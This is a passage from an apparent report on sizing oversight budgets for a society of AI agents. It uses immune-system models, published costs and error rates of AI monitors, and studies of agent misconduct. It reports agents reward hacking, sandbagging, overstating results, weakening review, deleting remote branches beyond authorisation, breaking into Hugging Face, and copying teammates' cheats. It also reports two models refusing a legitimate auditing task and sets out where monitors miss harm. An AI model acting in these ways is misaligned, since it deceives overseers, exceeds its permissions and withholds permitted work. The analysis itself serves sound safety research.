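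Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, partly support the theory. Andrew McCall and James Fordyce (2010) compared chemical defences in different parts of plants. Young leaves, which are usually more valuable to a plant because they have longer to gather light, were better defended than old ones. The evidence that plants defend flowers more than leaves was weaker. Kasey Barton and Julia Koricheva (2010) studied how defences change as plants grow. A seedling has few leaves, so losing one is especially dangerous, and the theory in its simplest form predicts strong defences from the start. In woody plants, however, chemical defences increased during the seedling stage. Very young plants may lack the resources to make them earlier.

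All these tests are weakened by the difficulty of measuring value independently. Biologists often assume that a flower is worth more than a leaf, but few have measured how losing each one affects the plant's reproduction. An AI society would have better information, because it could look up which systems an agent can reach and estimate what the society would lose if those systems failed. The seedling result suggests that a new service may handle valuable data well before it earns enough to pay for its own monitoring, so the society may need to fund that monitoring centrally.

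### Dividing effort among threats

Effort can be matched to risk without being proportional to it. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015) asked how a body with a limited number of immune receptors should divide them among pathogens. The best division usually gives rare pathogens more receptors than they would get in proportion to their frequency.

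In the simplest case, each receptor recognises one pathogen, and harm grows in proportion to the number of encounters between receptors and pathogen before the first match. If a fraction *P* of receptors fits a pathogen, the first match takes 1/*P* encounters on average. If *Q* is the probability that the next infection is by that pathogen, the expected harm is the sum of *Q*/*P* over all pathogens. Moving a few receptors to a pathogen reduces its contribution at the rate *Q*/*P*². At the best division, this rate is the same for every pathogen, since otherwise moving receptors between two of them would help. Therefore

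*P* is proportional to √*Q*

Take three threats that account for 90%, 9% and 1% of attacks.

| | Share of attacks | Equal division | Proportional division | Square-root division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 90% | 33% | 90% | 70% |
| Threat B | 9% | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Threat C | 1% | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| Average encounters before a match | | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Proportional division does no better than ignoring the frequencies. It finds the common threat quickly but takes 100 encounters on average to find the rarest one. The square-root rule reduces the average delay by about 40%.

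The best division also depends on how fast harm grows. If harm is proportional to the number of encounters raised to the power α (a different α from the one in the earlier model), *P* is proportional to *Q*^(1/(1+α)). With α = 3, the three threats should get 53%, 30% and 17% of the receptors. The faster harm accelerates, the more equal the shares should be, because a long delay in finding a rare threat does much more harm. If harm levels off, the best division may give the rarest threats no receptors, since the body would usually find them too late to make a difference.

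Severity counts the same way as frequency. Threat C is 90 times rarer than threat A, but if it did 90 times as much harm, it should get as many receptors. For an AI society, this means multiplying each threat's frequency by its severity before taking the square root.

Each real receptor recognises many similar shapes. When Mayer and colleagues included this in their model, the best collection was a limited number of receptor types, spaced far enough apart to cover everything with little overlap. Two individuals who had met slightly different mixtures of pathogens ended up with mostly different receptors but almost the same coverage. Two AI monitors could likewise cover the same threats with quite different detectors, which would also make them less likely to share blind spots.

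The immune system can reach this division without a central planner. In the model, receptor cells multiply when they catch a pathogen and compete with one another for the catches. The square-root rule emerges only if the stimulation each cell receives from a given pathogen falls with the square of the number of cells competing for it. If the cells shared a fixed amount of stimulation per attack, their numbers would instead be proportional to how often each pathogen attacks. An AI society that funded its monitors according to how many cases they caught could therefore spend too much on common threats and too little on rare ones.

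William Press found in 2009 that screeners looking for a rare offender should likewise select people in proportion to the square root of their estimated risk. If they select in direct proportion to risk, they waste effort rechecking the same innocent high-risk people. Press's rule assumes that screeners do not remember whom they have cleared. A monitor with good records could avoid the repetition, although an agent it cleared last week might have turned harmful since.

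### How many layers of defence

Bacteria protect themselves from viruses with several systems, such as enzymes that cut up viral DNA and mechanisms that make an infected cell kill itself before the virus can multiply. A typical cell has five or six, although biologists have discovered roughly ten times as many. Ispolatov, Lekontseva and Severinov (2025), in *The number of immune defense and counter-defense systems*, modelled why cells do not accumulate more.

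In their simulations, each layer of defence slows a cell's growth by 10% and reduces attacks by 30%. Viruses can add counter-defences, each of which cancels one layer but slows the virus's own reproduction by 10%. Layers accumulate until one more would slow a cell's growth by more than the protection is worth. Cells ended up with at most six layers if each one removed 10% of the growth that remained, and four if each removed 10% of the original growth. With the first of these assumptions, the maximum is approximately

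ln[δ*a*/(*G*(*a* − *c*))] / ln[(1 − *c*)(1 − *v*)]

where *a* is the reduction in attacks from each layer, *c* and *v* are the costs of a layer to the cell and the virus, δ is the death rate of viruses, and *G* combines the growth and attack rates with the number of cells the environment can support. With *a* = 0.3, *c* = *v* = 0.1, δ = 1 and *G* = 5, the formula gives 5.7, which rounds up to the six layers in the simulation.

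Ispolatov and colleagues put the limit at around ten layers, but it rose to 14 when each layer used 5% of resources and fell to three when each used 15%. These results contradict their conclusion that the limit depends only weakly on how much each layer uses. The limit is much less sensitive to *G*, which appears only inside a logarithm. For an AI society, the number of worthwhile layers would therefore depend more on the resources each layer uses than on the size of the society or the rate of attacks.

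Specialised layers protect a cell less than general ones. In the simulations so far, any counter-defence could cancel any layer. When each counter-defence worked against only one defence, the maximum number of layers fell from four to two. A new specialised layer adds nothing against viruses that already have the counter to it, but it slows the cell's growth as much as a general layer does. The model also assumes that all cells and viruses mix freely. In soil, where they do not, separate populations can evolve different defences, which may be one reason biologists have found so many kinds.

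The arms race also means that defences slow a cell's growth without reliably protecting it. A cell with six layers of defence grows at 53% of its original rate, yet a virus with six counter-defences attacks it as often as it would attack a cell with no defences. In many of the simulations, the strain with no defences was among the most numerous, probably because it grows fastest and is no more exposed to fully equipped viruses than the others. If attackers can learn to evade a monitor, an AI society would need to keep testing old layers against current attacks, because a layer that no longer stops anything still uses resources on every task.

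## What monitoring AI costs now, and how often it errs

AI companies have begun to publish how much compute their monitors use and how often those monitors make mistakes. Each figure is a percentage of something different, so a 20% overhead at one company may use a smaller share of its resources than a 5% overhead at another.

### How much compute monitors use

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models being monitored, though the share varies widely between workloads. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after two events in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

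The monitoring covers evaluations and trial-and-error training in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers everything Astra does with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

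The 20% is a percentage of the monitored inference, not of OpenAI's total resources. If that inference makes up a fraction *c* of all the company's other computing, monitoring takes

0.2*c*/(1 + 0.2*c*)

of the total. This is 2% if *c* is a tenth and 9% if *c* is a half. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors.

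The figure also leaves out staff time and delayed research. OpenAI stopped trial-and-error training of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some of the new security measures, such as cutting research computers off from the internet, only limit damage, so they don't count toward the oversight share.

Monitoring can use much less compute when it looks for one narrow kind of harm. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers look for users seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to compute use and the new one adds about 1%. These classifiers guard against misuse by people rather than misconduct by agents, but they are the best-documented example of staged monitoring.

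*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The last column shows the number of serious failures that hired testers found while trying to get past each design.

| Design | Compute used for monitoring (earlier design = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
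| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

If the earlier design added 23.7% to compute, the last one would add 3.5% of that, or 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's "about 1%".

Staging accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. Newer classifiers and more efficient software cut the compute to a third by themselves, and adding a first stage then cut it roughly in half. If the first check uses *c*₁ per conversation, the second uses *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *e* of conversations, the average is

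*c*₁ + *ec*₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute per conversation as the larger one, and it sent about 10% of conversations to the larger one. Together they used about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every conversation (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43), and the small classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of that total.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Since *c*₁ is close to zero and the probe passes on 5.5% of conversations, the average falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43.

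When the first check uses almost no compute, the total compute for monitoring depends on how much that check passes on to later checks. If harm is rare, nearly everything it passes on is harmless, so halving its false alarms would almost halve the total. A society could only use probes on agents whose internal activity its monitors can read.

Anthropic says refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the rate that the original system's developers reported in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design and set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The rebuilt version refused 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic.

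Most of the 87% fall therefore happened before staging was added. The final design refuses about a third less often than the rebuilt version, but slightly more often than the two-classifier design. Staging mainly saved compute. It may also have reduced misses, but the final design had only one failure in about 198,000 queries, so its advantage over the earlier design (13 failures in 695,000) could be chance.

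### Checking what agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces those requests. Most actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code can automatically read files and edit those inside the user's project. The classifier runs a fast yes-or-no check on the rest, then a slower check with step-by-step reasoning on whatever the first one flags.

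| Cases | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches (separate versions of the code) on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

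The second check removes 95% of the false alarms and lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first check caught. On the curve used earlier for the best threshold, this raises discrimination (γ) from about 32 to about 440. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only nine misses among 52 actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, adding the second check does more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 800 times as bad as a false alarm. The first check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones on average. With both checks, the system would block 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 harmful ones.

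That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because after a false alarm in auto mode the agent usually makes one more attempt and finds another way to do the job, whereas a miss could let it delete a company's database. For irreversible actions, it may be better to ask a person as soon as the first check raises a flag. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on critical systems.

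Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions that need checking, and each has a 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55%. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent continue after a block and handing control back to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic says the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per action, but it has not published auto mode's compute overhead as a percentage. AgentBouncer's compute overhead was 38%.

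### People as monitors

In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default for many customers after comparing it with human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

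Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have helped little, because the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people to catch too, which is the problem of shared blind spots that Banu's formula describes.

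The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The threshold formula assumes that a monitor's sensitivity stays the same however many cases it handles, which is false for people. Sending human reviewers too many false alarms will therefore make them miss more real ones.

The experiment probably exaggerates human carelessness, because the testers' own work was not at risk. However, real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which suggests that many click through without reading. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. People may therefore be more useful reviewing a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones.

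Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment. This is a more serious limitation, because a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Neither percentage applies to ordinary sessions, because flagged sessions are a small and unusual group.

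A monitor's contribution depends on the agent it watches. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested several models against prompt injection, with 720 attempts on each. OpenAI's automatic review reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. Against Anthropic's newest models, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. Auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent in that test, as one would expect if training and oversight are substitutes.

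Monitors also need maintenance. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

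### Reading the logs afterwards

Some monitoring happens after the work is done, when an AI auditor reads the record of what an agent did. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report from November 2026, says that auditors catch about 98% of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) but raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The original study is a pilot by Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

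Hall and Thompson used MALT (METR, 2025), a collection of 10,919 agent logs from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The logs record 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, and human reviewers labelled some of the logs for misconduct. METR had already tested AI auditors on MALT, and Hall and Thompson repeated those tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused the task.

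With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's true abilities). The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real cases, because researchers typically produced the examples by instructing a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from its recorded reasoning.

With 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches, 40% of flags are right. At a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this happens when about 3.3% of runs contain reward hacking. If only 0.1% of runs did, 2% of flags would be right.

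However, some of the alarms counted as false may be correct. METR presumed that 8,229 of the runs were harmless without reviewing each one, and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If a test treats these runs as harmless, it counts any real misconduct an auditor finds in them as a false alarm.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough where a society must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can allow for known error rates. If an auditor with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* flags a fraction *r* of runs, the base rate is

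(*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

If an auditor with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 7% of runs, the estimated base rate of misconduct is about 2.2%. When misconduct is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes this estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, the same share of flagged runs would give a base rate of only 1.1%.

Auditors miss far more when the misconduct is subtle. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two leading models each audited every research record twice, and each at least partly identified 17 of 33 planted faults. Three to six human audits of each record, pooled together, identified the same number. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an AI review panel missed the cheating in 33 of the 505 runs that contained it (6.5%). Sensitivity therefore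 has to be measured separately for each kind of harm, because the miss rate for obvious cheating is a poor guide to the rate for sabotage.

Investigating a serious incident takes far more resources than routine checks do. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. It had about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board to examine. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read this material and warned that those agents were often unreliable.

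Compute figures usually leave out the work of reviewing alerts and the storage of logs. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare AI monitoring with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They recommend monitoring the riskiest agents most heavily and recording only the details that matter. Risky activity is growing. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents edit files, run code or make payments rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents used.

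### How often agents misbehave

Published rates of misconduct range from almost zero to more than half of runs. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports how often each one cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

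The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating by AI models in its tests of their cyberattack skills. The institute treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates by model.

For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce. An AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. It looked for agents that overstated what they had achieved or weakened the review of their work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

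| Source | Setting | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Test scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios |
| The Next Web, on AISI's tests | Cyberattack tests | 9.1% to 14.1% for four of the models | 475 runs per model |
| Zhang, severe overstatement | Public coding sessions | 1.8% | 4,788 sessions |
| Zhang, severe weakening of review | Public coding sessions | 1.9% | 4,990 sessions |
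| Zhang, severe overstatement | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% | 3,627 sessions |
| Zhang, severe weakening of review | Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% | 3,671 sessions |

Gray Swan's percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Each scenario has to give the agent a way to cheat, which ordinary tasks may seldom do. The tracker also averages over its 25 scenarios, although some of the situations they represent may be much more common than others. The rates are imprecise too. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%.

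Instructions can change models' cheating rate severalfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with basic instructions and 8.5% of the time when the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, though, cheated more when instructed not to. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

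Other agents' behaviour affects cheating even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the cheat still cheated. A few cases can therefore quickly raise a society's base rate of cheating, and enforcement may need to remove a cheat from shared records as well as reject it. The way cheating spreads also makes an average misleading, because a 2% rate could be even across a society or concentrated in a few groups where nearly everyone cheats.

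The rate varies even in real use, as Zhang's two collections show. The judge's false alarms probably don't explain the higher figures, since the same judge found almost no severe cases in Transluce's sessions. The two groups may have used different models or given their agents different kinds of work. An AI society would have to keep measuring its own base rate, preferably by thoroughly auditing a random sample of tasks, because flagged cases don't include the ones the monitor misses.

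### How much the safeguards contribute

Low losses today do not show that today's monitoring is sufficient. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

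METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who rely on published error rates may therefore overestimate how well monitors work in practice.

If METR is right, losses from missed harmful acts, *M*(*x*), are low now largely for reasons unrelated to the oversight share, *x*. More capable agents could do much more damage with each harmful act that monitors miss, so a society's losses could be far larger even with the same monitors, the same share of compute and the same fraction of cases missed.

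## Working out a share, with numbers

To set a budget for oversight, a society needs to know how much its detectors improve as it spends more on them. The model below adds that relationship to Metcalf and Graham's threshold formula. The model is this report's own illustration, and nobody has tested it on a society of AI agents.

### From a threshold to a budget

Take the output of one average task as the unit. In this section, *A* is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the share of tasks that are harmless, and *B* is the loss that a detection averts multiplied by the base rate. If the monitor flags a fraction *f* of harmless tasks, the average loss per task is

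*Af* + *B*e^(−γ*f*)

plus the cost of responding to real cases, which does not affect the best threshold because *B* already allows for it. The loss is smallest when *A* = γ*B*e^(−γ*f*). The monitor then misses a fraction *A*/(γ*B*) of harmful tasks, so misses cost *A*/γ. Solving for *f* shows that false alarms cost (*A*/γ) ln(γ*B*/*A*). Together they come to

(*A*/γ)(1 + ln(γ*B*/*A*))

This holds only if γ*B* is larger than *A*. A weaker detector is not worth acting on, and the society loses *B*.

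Now suppose that spending *c* per task buys discrimination in proportion, so that γ = *kc*. The total to minimise is

*c* + (*A*/*kc*)(1 + ln(*kcB*/*A*))

Its slope is zero when

1 = (*A*/*kc*²) ln(*kcB*/*A*)

Multiplying both sides by *c* gives *c* = (*A*/γ) ln(γ*B*/*A*). The right side is the loss from false alarms, so the best amount to spend on detection equals that loss.

This is because a detector with a 1% higher γ can catch the same harmful tasks with about 1% fewer false alarms. If 1% more spending buys that improvement, it saves about 1% of the false-alarm loss, so the increase is worthwhile until spending equals that loss.

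Detectors may improve more slowly than spending rises. If γ = *kc*^β, with β below 1, then 1% more spending raises γ by only β%. In symbols, an extra unit of γ saves (*A*/γ²) ln(γ*B*/*A*), and an extra unit of spending buys βγ/*c* units of γ. Multiplying the two gives β/*c* times the false-alarm loss, and setting this equal to 1 gives

*c* = β × loss from false alarms

The power law is a convenient assumption. *NOVA* (2026), a model of scientific discovery by AI, similarly assumes that false positives fall as a power of the compute spent on checking, and calls that assumption stylised.

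### A worked example

Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, missing a harmful task destroys the output of 2,000 tasks, and a false alarm wastes half a task. Then *A* is almost exactly 0.5 and *B* is 0.2, so a society with no oversight would lose 20% of its output. Suppose also that spending 1% of output on oversight gives a γ of 1,000, which makes *k* 100,000.

The equation for *c* has to be solved by trial, because *c* is on both sides. The answer is about 0.52% of output. Spending that much gives a γ of about 516, at which the monitor catches 99.5% of harmful tasks and flags 1% of harmless ones. False alarms reduce output by another 0.52% and misses by 0.10%, so the total loss, including the spending on monitoring, is 1.1%. The monitor saves nearly 19% of output even though only about one flag in 100 is correct.

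| Change to the example | Best spending | False alarms | Misses | Total | With no oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 20% |
| Harm twice as severe | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.09% | 1.2% | 40% |
| Harm ten times rarer | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.9% | 2% |
| False alarms four times as costly | 0.95% | 0.95% | 0.21% | 2.1% | 20% |
| Detection ten times dearer | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.35% | 3.2% | 20% |
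| Diminishing returns (β = 0.5, with 1% still buying a γ of 1,000) | 0.26% | 0.52% | 0.10% | 0.9% | 20% |

Doubling the severity of harm hardly changes the best budget, because the monitor already catches nearly all of it. The best budget depends much more on the resources detection requires and the loss from a false alarm. It grows roughly with the square root of each, so quadrupling the loss from a false alarm almost doubles the best budget. A society unsure of its budget would learn more from measuring those two quantities than from refining its estimate of the severity of harm.

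The budget does not have to be exact. Spending half or twice the best amount raises the total from 1.1% to about 1.4%. Spending a tenth of the best amount raises the total to 4.0%, and spending ten times as much as the best amount raises it to 5.2%.

The assumed overhead of detection is the weakest input. If Claude Code's auto mode, with a γ of about 440, had the 20% overhead that OpenAI reports for its own monitoring, the society would do best to spend 2.7% of its output on oversight, and its total loss would be 6.2%. At that overhead, the society should use a much weaker monitor, with a γ of about 59.

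Probes of a model's internal activity may provide some discrimination while using very little compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes worked about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. If probes supplied a γ of 100 without using any resources, and other detectors added to it, the best total γ in the example would still be 516, but spending would fall to 0.42%. The best level of spending would then be somewhat less than the false-alarm loss.

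The oversight share also includes investigation and enforcement. If half the loss from each false alarm were investigators' effort, the share would be about 0.77%. The total loss would not change, because the calculation already counts that effort as part of *A*. If each response to a real case used one task's output, the responses would add only 0.01 percentage points.

### The highest worthwhile share

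In this model, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss without oversight. Write *x* for γ*B*/*A*. The rule *c* = (*A*/γ) ln(γ*B*/*A*) then becomes

*c*/*B* = ln(*x*)/*x*

which is never above 1/e, or 37%. In the example, the ceiling is 7.4% of output.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found the same ceiling in 2002 for spending on computer security. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains, their model starts with the probability that attackers will breach a set of data and the loss if they do. Spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less. For two broad classes of curves relating spending to that probability, the best amount to spend was at most 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to budgets for reviewing AI agents' actions, and treats any programme that spends more as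 over-insured.

That is too strict, because the ceiling depends on the assumed curve. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves on which enough spending removes the threat completely. Some of them justify spending 50% of the expected loss, and others nearly 100%. For example, if $90 would eliminate an expected loss of $100, and any smaller sum would remove only a proportional part, the best choice is to spend $90. A budget above 37% may therefore be justified, but it needs a good explanation.

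In the model above, the best oversight budget is zero unless *x* is above about 3.5. As detection takes more resources, the best budget rises to about 7% of output, then drops to zero once detection takes roughly 800 times as much as in the example. At that point, a budget large enough to make the monitor useful would use up everything it saved.

### Harm that no monitor can detect

The model assumes that a monitor can catch any harmful task if enough false alarms are allowed, but some harm may leave no evidence it can see. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing agents' outputs does not reliably catch their errors. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that detection depends on both how much the monitored AI's outputs reveal and how well the monitor reads them. Spending more on the monitor improves only how well it reads them.

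Suppose that 5% of harmful tasks in the example are undetectable at any threshold. They reduce output by 1%, raising the total loss from 1.1% to 2.1%. The best amount to spend on monitoring hardly changes, at 0.51%. Doubling that spending would raise the total loss to 2.4%, because the extra monitoring would use more resources than it saved and would not reduce the undetectable harm.

Containment would help more. If narrower permissions halved the damage from every harmful task, the total would fall by about 0.57% of output, so it would be worth spending up to that much on them. Training that halved the number of harmful tasks would be worth the same.

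To estimate how much harm its monitor can't detect at any threshold, a society can plant harmful test cases and lower the threshold for raising an alarm. On the model's curve, doubling the false-alarm rate squares the fraction missed, so a monitor that misses 10% should then miss only 1%. If it still misses 6%, nearly all of those cases are probably undetectable, or at least far harder to detect. The society should repeat the test with each new generation of agents, because their outputs may become less informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* calls such a decline in a model's written reasoning a critical warning that developers should rely less on that reasoning.

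### When one miss can end the society

Average loss is the wrong measure if a single miss can end the society. A small chance of losing everything can have the same average as a steady run of small losses, but the society can recover only from the small losses.

Suppose the society in the example performs 10 billion tasks a year. Of these, 1 million are harmful, and 100 of the harmful ones would end the society if missed. With the budget that minimised average loss, the society misses about 0.5% of harmful tasks. If it misses those 100 at the same rate, its chance of ending is about 38% a year.

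The society could instead cap the chance of ruin at 0.1% a year. With 100 ruinous attempts, the monitor may then miss no more than one in 100,000. This requires e^(−γ*f*) to be 0.00001, or γ*f* to be about 11.5. The cheapest way to meet the cap makes *c* + *Af* as small as possible while keeping *kcf* at 11.5. The answer is

*c* = *Af* = √(11.5*A*/*k*)

or about 0.76% of output. Spending again equals the loss from false alarms, and the two together come to about 1.5%.

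Spending an extra quarter of a percent of output to cut the chance of ruin from 38% to 0.1% seems worthwhile. The society would do even better if it could tell in advance which tasks could cause ruin. If these were 1% of all tasks, it could apply the stricter monitoring to them alone, and average spending would stay at about 0.52%.

Both figures depend on the detector catching 99.999% of ruinous attempts, which would be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one case in 100,000, testers would have to plant about 300,000 cases and see it catch every one. If one ruinous attempt in 10,000 were undetectable, the chance of ruin would be at least 1% a year, ten times the cap, however much the society spent on monitoring. If one in 100 were undetectable, the society could meet the cap only by cutting ruinous attempts from 100 a year to fewer than one a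 decade, either through training or by ensuring that no single agent had the power to end the society.

A yearly cap also adds up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of ruin over a century is nearly 10%.

An alternative to a cap is to put a price on survival. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does this for the United States, and comes closer than other published work to calculating a share. In Jones's model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction from AI. If *s* is the share of income they spend on lowering the risk, the best choice satisfies

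*s*/(1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years' worth. With a 1% risk and an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones considers low, the formula gives about 1.8% of income.

Jones's fuller calculation includes a part of the risk that no spending can remove. If that part is half of a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If it is 80% of that risk, the best amount falls to 5.9%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

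These percentages are much higher than those in the worked example because they are based on a price for human lives and cover every way of reducing the risk, including research. They are not estimates of an oversight share, but they show how the two approaches differ when risk is hard to reduce. With a price on survival, a society may accept the risk and spend nothing, whereas under a cap it must keep looking for a way to meet the limit or give up the dangerous activity.

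### Checking an existing budget

A society that already monitors its agents can use the model to check its spending. It should start with the threshold, because a badly set threshold distorts the losses from both false alarms and misses. At the best threshold, the loss from false alarms is −ln(*m*) times the loss from misses, where *m* is the fraction of harmful tasks that the monitor misses. For a monitor that misses 5%, the factor is about 3. If its false alarms waste 0.6% of output, the loss from misses should be about 0.2%. If that loss is 1%, the monitor should raise more alarms.

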